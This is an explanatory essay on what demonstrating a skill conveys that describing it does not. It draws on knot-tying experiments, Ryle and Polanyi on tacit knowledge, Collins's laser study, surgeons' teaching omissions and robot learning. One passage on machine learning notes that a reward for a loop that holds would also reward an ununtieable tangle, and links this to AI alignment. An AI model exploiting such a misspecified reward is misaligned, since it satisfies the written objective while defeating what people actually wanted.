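# Learning from Demonstration: What Showing a Skill Conveys That Describing It Does Not

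## What is the difference between showing a skill and describing it?

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill by watching someone perform it. Children learn to tie their shoelaces this way, apprentices pick up much of a trade, and engineers train robots on recordings of people at work. Usually, the alternative is for the skilled person to describe what to do in speech, writing or symbols. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have often held that a demonstration conveys something that a description does not. This seems right for swimming but doubtful for long division. Whether it is true depends largely on what people mean when they call a piece of knowledge impossible to put into words.

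### One knot, told and shown

A bowline is a knot that makes a fixed loop in the end of a rope. Sailors use it to fasten a mooring line to a ring or a post. The *Bowline Tutorial* from IGKT Solent, a branch of the International Guild of Knot Tyers, explains how to tie it in five steps. The tyer first forms a loop part way along the cord, then brings the working end (the short free end) up through the loop from underneath. Next, the tyer passes the working end behind the standing end (the long part that leads to the load), just above the loop, and takes it back down through the loop. The last step is to pull the knot tight. Learners can remember the steps with a story about a rabbit that comes up out of its hole, runs round the back of a tree, takes fright and runs back down.

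The steps do not tell a beginner whether the free end or the long part of the rope should lie on top where they cross to make the first loop. TreeStuff, a supplier of tree-climbing gear, warns that the knot will not work with the long part in front. The steps also leave open whether the rabbit runs round the tree clockwise or counter-clockwise. According to Knots 3D's *Bowline*, an entry in a knot-tying app's catalogue, one direction gives the common bowline and the other a different knot, the cowboy bowline. That mistake is less serious. Animated Knots' *Bowline Knot* reports that the cowboy, or left-handed, version performs satisfactorily and even stands up better to a force that spreads the loop, though its tail is more likely to catch on a neighbouring rope. Still, the beginner has not tied the knot in the lesson and has no way of knowing it.

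Now suppose a teacher ties the bowline slowly while the beginner watches. The beginner can see at a glance which strand lies over the other and which way the end goes round, and this settles both choices. The beginner also sees things the rabbit story leaves out, such as how big to make the first loop and how one hand holds the crossing in place while the other feeds the end through.

Watching a skill can also leave a learner unsure of details. Scanlon, Lobb and colleagues (2019), in *Unknotting the interactive effects of learning processes on cultural evolutionary dynamics*, asked 101 students to copy a granny or reef knot from a silent video. Each of these knots consists of two simple half-knots, one on top of the other, and each half can twist left or right. The video showed only a pair of hands, filmed from the position of someone sitting opposite. The students saw it three times and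 could practise as they watched. Most often they tied the knot shown, and the most common error was to tie its mirror image. Viewpoint is a likely cause, since students had to take the demonstrator's perspective to get the twists right, though the study had no over-the-shoulder video for comparison. The researchers label the knots LL, RR, LR and RL, and a reader who knows the convention can tell from the two letters which way each half twists, which some viewers of the video had to guess.

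Watching someone tie a bowline once also teaches little about when to use it. Nobody can tie or untie the knot while the standing end is under load, so it is a poor choice for a mooring line that may have to come off in a hurry. It can also work loose when slack. Some texts recommend a tail twelve times the rope's circumference, or more than eighteen inches on a half-inch rope, although few people leave that much. Animated Knots covers all this in a few sentences, but someone watching the knot being tied sees only one tail length and cannot tell whether it matters.

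Looking more closely may not help. In *Tangled physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) showed people pairs of simple knots and asked which would take more force to undo. Some of the knots were several times stronger than others, but people's answers did not track the differences, whether they saw photographs, computer renderings, videos or photographs with diagrams of the structure. They failed even when they could correctly identify how the knots differed. A teacher who pulled on two knots until one gave way would show the difference, so the failure reflects the limits of this kind of looking rather than of showing in general.

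### Demonstration, description and what the learner copies

A *demonstration*, in the wide sense common in robotics, is any performance of a task that a learner observes, whether or not the performer means to teach. A *description* is an account in words or symbols of how to do a task, or of what counts as doing it well. Many writers on teaching use "demonstration" more narrowly. Gärdenfors (2017), in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, reserves it for intentional teaching in which the demonstrator actually performs the actions, makes sure the learner is attending, intends the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and slows down or exaggerates some of them to make the important features stand out. If the teacher only mimes the actions, as when a tennis coach swings an arm with no ball, Gärdenfors calls it pantomime.

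The wide sense is more useful for comparing people with machines, but it covers both watching someone do a task and watching someone teach it. Young chimpanzees watch adults crack palm nuts with stones, and the adults rarely correct or encourage them. Gärdenfors reports that the young can take up to four years to become proficient. Adults showing a task to a child, by contrast, exaggerate their movements and pause before and after the task. Such teaching needs no words. In the experiment reported in *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*, participants tied knots for a silent camera as if for someone who did not know how. By choosing what to slow down, a teacher helps the learner pick out the movements that matter. Someone watching a sailor tie up a boat in the rain has to work out without that help which movements belong to the knot and which are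 due to cold fingers. However, a performance slowed for a beginner is no longer quite how the expert does the job.

Learners also take different things from a performance. *Imitation* means copying the actions that produced a result. *Emulation* means reproducing the result by whatever actions the learner finds. A person who watches someone tie a bowline and moves the rope the same way is imitating. Someone who studies a finished bowline and works out a way to tie another is emulating, and doesn't need to see one being tied.

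Emulation can be enough for an easy task. Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017), in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, gave 115 students an unfamiliar knot to tie, and some of them had only a finished example and a picture of it to learn from. On a scale from 1 (no part right) to 5 (perfect), this group averaged 4.78 and 5.00 on the two easy knots, but 2.67 on the hardest, a rescue knot called the Purcell Prusik loop. Students who also had pictures of each stage averaged 2.00 on that knot, and across the difficult knots the pictures made no reliable difference. Students who had both the pictures and an experienced partner averaged 4.60. This is good evidence that teachers help, but the partners were free to talk, to show and to comment on the learner's attempts, and the researchers could not record which of these they did, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came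 from demonstration.

*Know-how* is knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is the case, a contrast that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous. *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a swimming instructor who points to a swimmer and tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes the instructor and so knows a fact about how to swim, but would still drown if thrown into the pool. Watching therefore doesn't teach a skill by itself any more than listening does. Either can give the learner something to work from, but many skills also require practice. A fair comparison of showing with telling therefore has to allow the same practice after each.

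*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that guides what a person does but that the person does not, or cannot, put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Tacit knowledge overlaps with know-how, but they are not the same. A sailor who can tie a bowline and explain every crossing has know-how, but the parts the sailor can explain are not tacit. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say which features they recognise. That knowledge is tacit, although recognising a face is hardly a technique that anyone set out to learn.

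### Three meanings of "cannot be said"

The phrase "does not, or cannot" in that definition covers two very different cases. The Alignment Forum's *Tacit Knowledge* page, a short entry on a discussion site for AI researchers, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that "can't properly be transmitted via verbal or written instruction". This makes a strong conclusion true by definition. When an explanation fails, it may be that nobody said the missing thing, that this teacher could not say it, or that no usable words could say it.

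Instructions for the bowline's first loop can omit a detail that one sentence would supply. IGKT Solent doesn't say which strand goes on top. Wilderness College, telling the same rabbit story, has the learner cross the short end above the standing part, and adds as a reminder that a tree grows up from its roots, which are underground. *Post‐Learning Verbal Information Changes Visual and Motor Memory for Hand‐Manipulative Tasks* (Huff and Maurer, 2014) suggests that language can convey such a detail precisely. Huff and Maurer taught 86 novices a variant of the bowline, then gave half of them a misleading description in which the rope crossed from left to right at one point instead of from right to left. The description altered both visual and motor memory of the knot at exactly that crossing, which would be unlikely if words could not convey a crossing's direction.

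A teacher may also be unable to put into words what a description leaves out. Imagine a fisherman who has tied bowlines for forty years but, without a rope, cannot say which way the end goes round. He has to tie one and look. The knowledge is tacit for him, and more questions may not draw it out, but someone watching him could write down the steps in a minute. The case shows a limit in the fisherman's ability to explain the knot. A more articulate expert, a patient observer, or a film that someone else can slow down and annotate might supply the missing description.

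The claim that no usable words could convey a skill is much harder to prove than the weaker claims, because it is about every possible describer. Even a hundred failed explanations do not rule out a better one. Everyday evidence, such as a manual that did not work or an expert lost for words, usually supports only one of the weaker claims. The word "usable" is necessary because a long enough table of numbers could describe the whole performance by giving the position of every part of the rope at every instant. No beginner could tie a knot from that table, though a computer might. Whether a skill can be put into words therefore depends partly on who the learner is and what they can already do, so anyone making this claim should specify the learner.

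### Teaching a machine by the same routes

Anyone who wants a machine to perform a task faces a similar choice. For example, a robot might have two arms, a camera and a length of rope. Its behaviour comes from a *policy*, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does and is usually a trained network. If o is the current camera image and a is a movement of the arms, the policy π computes a = π(o) many times a second. The engineer needs a π that ties bowlines, and a person can supply several kinds of input to help produce one.

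A demonstration can be recorded as a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions in one performance. For example, a person steers a robot's arms by remote control to tie a knot, while a computer stores each image with the movement that followed it as (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), .... Training then adjusts the robot's policy until its output for each stored image is close to the movement the person made. Engineers call this form of imitation behavioural cloning. Nobody has to mention which strand lies on top, because the recording includes that detail if the camera had a clear view. It also includes the person's hesitations and slips.

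Another is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is. A programmer might award 1 if the finished loop holds when a motor pulls on it, and 0 if it slips. The machine tries different movements, and training adjusts the policy to make those that lead to higher totals more frequent. This resembles emulation in that the result is fixed and the actions are open. It is also a kind of description, because someone has to write down in symbols what counts as success.

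The third possibility is an instruction in ordinary language, such as "tie a bowline in the free end". The policy takes the words as input along with the image. This works only if earlier training has connected such words with movements. That training is why the instruction can be short, just as "tie a bowline" is enough for a sailor but useless to someone who has never heard of the knot.

The reward function in this example would give full reward to a hard tangle that happened to include a loop, because the tangle would hold under the motor's pull, though it might take a knife to undo. A bowline is useful largely because it unties easily once the load is off. The programmer wanted that too but did not write it down. AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, faces the same difficulty with aims that are much harder to specify than a knot. If people cannot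 fully state what they want, their behaviour may provide more information about it. A sailor who always ties a bowline, when other knots would also make a loop, gives an observer some reason to think that easy untying matters, even if the sailor never mentions it. The observer could be wrong, since the sailor may tie bowlines out of habit or know no other knot.

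## Why might a skill be impossible to put into words?

Even if every attempt to explain a skill has failed, a usable explanation may still exist. Showing that a skill cannot be put into words therefore requires an argument about what skill is or what language can do. The two best-known arguments come from Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi, and neither quite establishes what people often cite it for.

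### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argued against the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some truth or rule and then apply it. He called those who held this view intellectualists.

1. Suppose people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule for the action, and consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is also something people do, and they can do it well or badly.
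3. To consider the rule intelligently, they would first have to consider a rule for considering rules, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before starting to act, yet people do act intelligently.
5. So people can act intelligently without first considering a rule.

Ryle describes a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent might memorise them all and still play badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim at the right moment or doesn't see how it fits the position. If he were given a further maxim about when to use the others, he would also have to know when and how to apply that one. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about instruction manuals. The reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it, and if that knowledge came from a second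 manual, following that one would take skill too.

Every description probably relies on some skill the reader already has, but that doesn't mean there is a skill no description can convey. Similarly, a dictionary is useless to someone who knows no words, even though every word in it has a definition.

Ryle also thought skills could be described. When someone knows how to cook omelettes or persuade juries, he wrote, it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for what they do. He later wrote that experts in such fields as mathematics and tactics cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. The two remarks are consistent if stating a method differs from giving someone mastery of it. Mrs Beeton's recipes describe how good cooks cook, but nobody becomes a good cook by reciting them. For mastery, Ryle prescribed exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired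 by "examples and precepts", which gives demonstrations and words much the same supporting role. The regress also affects demonstrations, because a novice who has watched a hundred good games still has to see which of those moves suits the position on the board.

Critics have mostly attacked the opening supposition. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that people can use their knowledge of a fact without stopping to consider it, as when someone who knows that a knob opens a door turns it. Ryle had anticipated a similar reply and dismissed the appeal to "implicit" knowledge of rules as an evasion, since a person might have all that knowledge and still perform like a fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that critics beg the question against him if they recast the dispute as one about mental states instead of acts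 of considering. Both sides can still agree that a learner needs to know how to use an instruction before it can help.

### Polanyi's cyclist

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with a cyclist who can ride but cannot say how. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements to achieve it. Polanyi held that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they merely rely on. They cannot simply switch their attention to the parts, because doing so spoils the performance, as when a batsman misses the ball because he is looking at the bat.

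The argument is sound enough for a cyclist in mid-ride, but being unable to attend to two things at once does not stop the cyclist from describing the movements later, or someone else from describing them. Polanyi discussed an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. They could not have said what they were doing, but the experimenters could, because they had amplified the muscle's electrical signals a million times. Polanyi answered such cases by saying that people had the skill before any such study, and could not then say what it consisted of. That is true, but it is a claim about particular people at a particular time.

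He even supplied part of the missing description of cycling himself. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, reproduces a formula from Polanyi's later work for a rider who starts to tip over. The rider should steer into a curve on the side of the imbalance, with radius

r ∝ v²/α,

where v is the speed and α the angle of imbalance. For the same tilt, a rider going twice as fast needs a curve of four times the radius. No human could ride by working this out on the road, although a robot with fast enough reactions might.

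Destin Sandlin, an experienced cyclist, had friends who built him a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way to the handlebars. One sentence describes the change completely, and according to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How*, he expected that understanding it would be enough to ride the bicycle, but he needed eight months of daily practice. There is no reason to think that watching someone else ride it would have saved him those months, although the case is often taken as evidence of the limits of verbal description.

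Polanyi's deeper argument concerns the learner. He wrote that to the extent that teaching relies on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not defined what the pupil has to do. Definitions of words for things in the world ultimately rest on pointing at examples, and the pupil has to work out what the teacher is pointing at. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell, which is what Polanyi said he meant by knowing things we cannot tell. But pointing is a way of showing, so if having to work out what the teacher means makes knowledge tacit, a demonstration leaves some of the knowledge tacit too.

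### The lasers that would not lase

The most famous evidence for tacit knowledge comes from physics laboratories. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, well above the pressures others had managed. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build it. He found seven that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each, then at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

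The written sources left out a requirement that turned out to be simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its resistance to a change in current) would be too high. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor near the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A written instruction to keep the top lead short would have helped them a good deal.

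Other obstacles had even less to do with the limits of language. Some scientists deliberately withheld details, and one admitted to telling the truth but "not the whole truth". Sometimes the written information was too demanding. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One group found this impossible, but another succeeded by filing the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

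The study is therefore weak evidence that words cannot convey a skill. It does not separate showing from telling, since a telephone call consists of words, and attempts that followed a visit often failed too. It is better evidence that contact with a working example can pass on something that nobody has identified. In the early days the builders did not know that the length of the lead mattered, but they copied the layout, which included a short lead. Someone describing the device would have had no reason to stress the lead's length.

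Thornton doubts that this was tacit *knowledge* at all. If nobody knew about the lead, nobody was failing to express knowledge of it, and its length was a by-product of copying. I think he is right about the word, but copying still has an advantage.

### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins later decided that his early work had mixed together three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective (*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, 2010).

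Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book, Collins says that much of what the laser builders picked up was of this kind, and that people can make it explicit at least a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what human bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins counts this as explicable in principle too, but in a special sense. According to the survey *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), people can explicate somatic knowledge by getting a machine to reproduce the skill. Thornton objects that this changes the subject from what a person knows to how a task works. A skilled typist who cannot say where the keys are is no more able to say it after an engineer builds a typing machine. The objection is fair, and being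 explicable in this sense does little to help a pupil who wants to be told how to balance.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. Collins argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may vary depends on what other people accept. In a more abstract example from his 1974 paper, pupils learning algebra must know that *x* usually means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for different numbers in different problems, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Anyone who tries to write out all such rules ends up with something like a list of every past use of *x*, which cannot determine what the next one means.

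Collins thinks this is the only kind that people cannot make explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. So by his account, none of the three is impossible in principle to put into words. Language models have since learned many social conventions from text, though mostly from examples of people following them rather than from statements of the rules.

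The fact that no rule covers every case also does not show that the teacher knows something unsaid. Thornton quotes Wittgenstein's remark on explaining a rule to a pupil: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." A teacher who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has no fuller statement of the rule to give. If so, a pupil who cannot continue the series lacks an ability rather than information the teacher left out.

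### Finer than any vocabulary

A skill may also be impossible to put into words because people can tell apart far more shades, faces and movements than they have words for. A description conveys only the differences that its words mark, so people perceive and act on differences that no description conveys. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this point about shades of colour in 1982. Polanyi had already made a similar point about faces, observing that most verbal descriptions of a person fit millions of others whom we could distinguish from that person at a glance. British police at the time gave witnesses a file of 550 facial features from which to assemble a likeness, but even that likeness was only one clue among others.

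Something can be hard to describe even when there are plenty of possible descriptions. If the 550 slides fell into five equal groups, they would yield about 16 billion faces, so the witness's difficulty lies partly in knowing which slides to pick. Numbers can also be as precise as anyone likes. Programmers specify a colour on a screen with three numbers from 0 to 255, which allows nearly 16.8 million combinations. A screen can display the exact shade from those numbers, but hardly anyone can picture it by reading them.

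Laboratory work can also depend on skills that are hard to put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly a sapphire crystal stops ringing. The crystal hung in a loop of thread that had to be greased. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Russian visitor showed the group how he greased a fine thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Collins says there is no vocabulary for the exact amount of grease or the degree of care the work requires. He calls what the group learned by seeing and feeling "ostensive knowledge".

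Still, someone could presumably weigh the grease. Collins himself suggests that experimenters could put some of the care into words by reporting how many months and runs a result took at first, and how many it takes now. The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they had learned was patience, and with such figures they would have known in advance how much they needed.

John McDowell gave the best-known reply to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994). He argued that someone looking at a colour can think of it as "that shade". The phrase is exactly as fine-grained as the person's perception, because the sample itself fixes its meaning. McDowell required that the person be able to recognise the shade for at least a short time afterwards, so that the phrase expresses a concept and not just a momentary reaction. Critics such as Sean Kelly have replied that people can see that two shades differ yet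 be unable to pick out either a moment later.

Even if McDowell achieves his aim of showing that thought can be as fine-grained as perception, it does not follow that words can convey a shade to someone who cannot see it, since a person who hears "that shade" over the telephone learns almost nothing about the color.

### "Open it like this"

Speakers use phrases such as "like this" and "this way" to point to how someone performs an action, just as they use "that shade" to point to a colour. Linguists call this *manner deixis*. An accompanying demonstration shows what the words leave out. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. A user designing a 3D scene says "put a door on the gate, opening like this" and traces an arc in the air with one hand.

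Twelve people used the system to reproduce movements they saw acted out in the scene. They declared 89% of trials complete when they could speak, point and demonstrate, and 47% when they could only speak. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of demonstrating, because the full version also let them point and show sizes with two hands. Pointing appeared in about four-fifths of their turns and demonstrated motion in about a fifth. The researchers did not establish a difference between the two versions in accuracy, time taken or number of words.

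The software estimates a hinge axis, a pivot, a range and a pace from the arc, and the user can then say "open it wider". So the movement could be described, at least as far as the door was concerned, but the user could convey it more easily by hand than by working out the numbers.

In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton come close to arguing that a sentence can count as a description even if it needs a demonstration to complete it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that nobody can codify tacit knowledge in words that work in every context, but that a practitioner can articulate all of it on the spot by demonstrating and saying things like "do this, here". *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014) objects that this redefines "tacit knowledge" and excludes most of Polanyi's examples.

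When comparing showing with telling, it is better not to count "Open it like this," said with a gesture, as a description. A description should still make sense when written down and sent to someone who wasn't there, and this sentence would not. The words do tell the viewer that the arc of the hand represents the door's movement and not, say, its shape, which the gesture alone might leave unclear. But the viewer learns how to open the door from the gesture.

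### Know-how as knowledge of a fact

Stanley and Williamson used the same kind of phrase to argue against Ryle that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their analysis, which Bzdak (2008) quotes in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some relevant way that she knows is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

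The last condition covers cases like the swimming instructor's pupil, who knows such a fact and would still drown. In Stanley and Williamson's analogy, John sees a man in a mirror whose trousers are on fire, and doesn't realise that the man is himself. He knows that *that man's* trousers are on fire. Once he thinks "*my* trousers are on fire", he is thinking of the same man and trousers, but in a way that makes him act. Similarly, the pupil and the instructor may know the same fact about a way of swimming, but only the instructor thinks of it in the practical way.

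Philosophers disagree about whether it helps to say that a skilled person thinks of a fact practically. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the basic problem: whatever the fact, it seems someone could know it and still lack the skill. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, gives the example of a person who knows that kicking the ball in a certain way is a way to score but may not know how to score. It is hard to say what thinking of a fact practically is, apart from having the skill.

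Even if the analysis were correct, it would not make skills easy to put into words. "This is a way to swim" states the fact only for someone who can see the way of swimming it refers to, and the sentence does not supply the practical way of thinking about it.

### Why not just tell people?

Opponents of the view that know-how is knowledge of a fact point to the ordinary difficulty of explaining a skill. If the view were right, they argue, telling should pass on know-how as easily as it passes on other facts. But a musician who can tell a friend where the concert is cannot pass on how to play the guitar in the same way. *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?* (Poston, 2016) presses this argument. Katherine Hawley had opened the question in *Testimony and Knowing How* (2010), where she pointed out that people learn a great deal from what others say without simply accepting a statement as true.

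Peet argues in *Testimonial Knowledge-How* (2019) that in easy cases someone can gain know-how just by accepting what a speaker says. Suppose a visitor cannot open the door of a holiday cottage, and the owner explains over the telephone that the handle has to go up while the key turns. This explanation is enough to teach the visitor how to open the door because the visitor can already lift a handle and turn a key. Guitar playing is different because a beginner cannot yet make many of the movements that the instructions would name.

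Another reply is that telling passes on the fact but not the practical way of thinking about it, so know-how can be knowledge of a fact and still be hard to convey. Cath (2017), in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, defends intellectualism against the objection. However, the comparison with John's trousers is awkward here, because shouting "your trousers are on fire!" gives him the first-person thought at once, whereas shouting "this is a way for you to swim!" does not give him the ability to swim. Poston also argues that know-how differs in important ways from knowledge about oneself.

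The dispute is about what kind of state know-how is, and resolving it would not establish what words can convey. A skill can be hard to describe without being impossible to describe. A demonstration does no better than a description at teaching the guitar, since a beginner who has watched a whole concert still cannot play.

### Which "cannot" do the arguments support?

The laser study mainly supports the weakest sense, that nobody said the missing thing. Its example of the short lead supports the middle sense, that a particular performer cannot say it, because the builders could not at first have said why a short lead mattered. Polanyi's argument about attention also supports the middle sense, because the performer cannot describe the skill, at least while performing it, though an observer with instruments might. The testimony objection adds only that many skills are hard to pass on by telling.

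Ryle's regress and Polanyi's point about the pupil's own effort imply that no possible description is enough by itself, but they imply the same about demonstrations. Collins's collective knowledge would be the clearest case of something no words could convey, but he offers this as a judgement about the foreseeable future, not a proof.

The best argument that some skills are impossible to put into words is that they depend on distinctions too fine for language, but its strength depends on the learner. For a person without instruments, there may be no usable words for exactly this much grease or exactly that shade, though a sample or demonstration can show it. The argument is much weaker for a machine that takes numbers as input.

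## How much do skilled people leave out when they explain?

Experts usually leave out a good deal when they explain what they do, often more than half in studies of surgeons. Researchers measure these omissions against a list of what the expert should have said, which they usually compile by questioning experts more closely. Anything that nobody managed to put into words is missing from that list, so the figures mostly count omissions that someone could later explain.

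### Surgeons teaching aloud

*Cognitive task analysis* is a set of methods for working out what people notice, think and decide as they do a job. The methods include observing people, asking them to think aloud, and interviewing them with probing questions, according to *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*. Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, worked with surgeons there to find out what they left out when teaching.

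For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega, Clark and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while a trainee with little experience of the procedure watched. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and an interviewer who had reviewed the films questioned them about their decisions. The team used the interviews to make a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions, and marked the transcripts of the teaching against it. They counted a step as "mentioned" if the surgeon said what to do, and as "explained" only if the surgeon said how to do it.

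| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to long practice, which lets surgeons carry out steps without conscious awareness until they have "literally lost access" to them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the team's method, because the missing checklist items came from interviews with the same three surgeons. Some of the omissions have a simpler explanation. A surgeon might not bother to mention checklist steps such as positioning the patient or lubricating the instrument to someone who is watching. Leaving out a decision, such as whether to give a drug or take a biopsy, matters more because the trainee may not see that there was anything to decide. The exact percentages deserve some caution, as a single analyst did the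 interviews and there was no agreed outside standard for the checklist.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. This time, three extra surgeons helped produce the list, which had 46 items. On average, the three surgeons who taught the operation left out 10 of 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of 27 actions and 3.6 of 5 decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, these surgeons described an average of 20 of the 46 items before prompting and 31 after it.

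Prompting recovered 11 of the 26 items that the average surgeon had missed. The other 15 could also be put into words, since they were on the list. A surgeon who never mentioned one may have been unable to recall it, or may do the operation differently. When researchers merge several experts' answers into one list, each expert looks less complete than they would against a list of their own practice.

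### Packing a box

People also leave things out when they explain rules they learned a few minutes earlier, so long practice cannot be the only reason. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, showed 35 people pictures of eight boxes, each packed with red, green and blue rectangles. The researchers had arranged the rectangles according to 12 undisclosed rules. Three rules governed the relative positions of the colours, for instance that blue objects were north of red ones. Three required each object to touch another of its own colour, three required it to fit into a corner formed by walls or other objects, and three required it to be inside the box.

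Participants then packed eight boxes on a screen, following whatever patterns they had noticed. They explained in ordinary English the patterns in their own boxes. Finally, the researchers introduced them to a formal language for spatial rules and asked them to write the patterns in it.

To find out what the packed boxes conveyed, a program searched for rules that held in all eight of a person's boxes, and then discarded those that could easily have held by accident. For each rule it estimated p, the share of the relevant objects that would satisfy the rule in boxes packed without it. If the person had placed n such objects, the program kept the rule only if

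pⁿ < 0.05.

For example, if each object had a 50% chance of satisfying a rule by luck, the chance of the person placing all 24 correctly by luck would be about one in 17 million. The table averages the results over each group of three rules.

| Rules | Recovered from packed boxes | Stated in English | Stated in the formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position of colours | 100% | 94% | 83% |
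| Touching the same colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Fitting into a corner | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| All 12 rules | 92% | 61% | 28% |

The widest gap between packing and English is for the rule that objects go inside the box. Anyone could have stated this rule, but only one person in 35 did, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention. A human helper would hardly need to be told, but a robot that followed the written explanations literally could leave everything on the table. Without those three rules, the averages are 97% for packing and 80% for English, a much smaller difference.

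People probably did poorly with the formal language because it was unfamiliar. Most could state in English that objects of one colour touched, but few managed to write it in a notation they had just been introduced to. The problem with English was its vagueness. Of the participants who wrote that a colour "clustered" around a corner, some always placed the objects against the walls, while others only put them nearby.

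Participants also judged two boxes packed by a computer, one using the rules inferred from their demonstrations and the other using the rules they had written in the formal language. They tended to agree that the first box matched their own patterns and to disagree that the second did. Nobody packed a box from the English explanations, so it is unclear how well a person or a language model would have done with them. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which formal rule an English sentence expresses takes judgement.

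The experiment also favoured demonstrations because the researchers chose the rules and wrote them in the same formal language that the program searched. When they let the program consider about ten times as many candidates, it inferred exactly the same rules, but every candidate was still a statement in that language. If a participant had cared about something the language could not express, such as the order in which to pack the objects, the program would have missed it and the score would not have dropped. The program's output was also a description, and the 12 rules fit into a few sentences of English. The study is therefore good evidence that people leave out things they could say, but it does not show that packing a box involves anything that can't be put into words.

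### Running a sugar factory

A more troubling possibility is that people learn to do something and then cannot describe it even when someone asks them directly. The best-known evidence comes from Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*. In one of their tasks, the player runs a simulated sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ on each turn. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, both from 1 to 12, then

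Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁.

So if the last output was 5,000 tons and the player employs 800 workers, the factory produces 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns the computer also shifts the result up or down by 1,000 tons. The player does not know the equation and has to keep output at 9,000 tons, with 8,000 and 10,000 also counting as hits.

In another task, players tried to make a computer "person" friendly by choosing how politely to treat it. Practice made them better at controlling it but no better at answering a questionnaire about how the system worked. When the experimenters explained the underlying rule, players did better on the questionnaire but not at control. Players who were better at control tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Nine of the ten correlations between the two scores were negative, although only one was statistically significant by itself.

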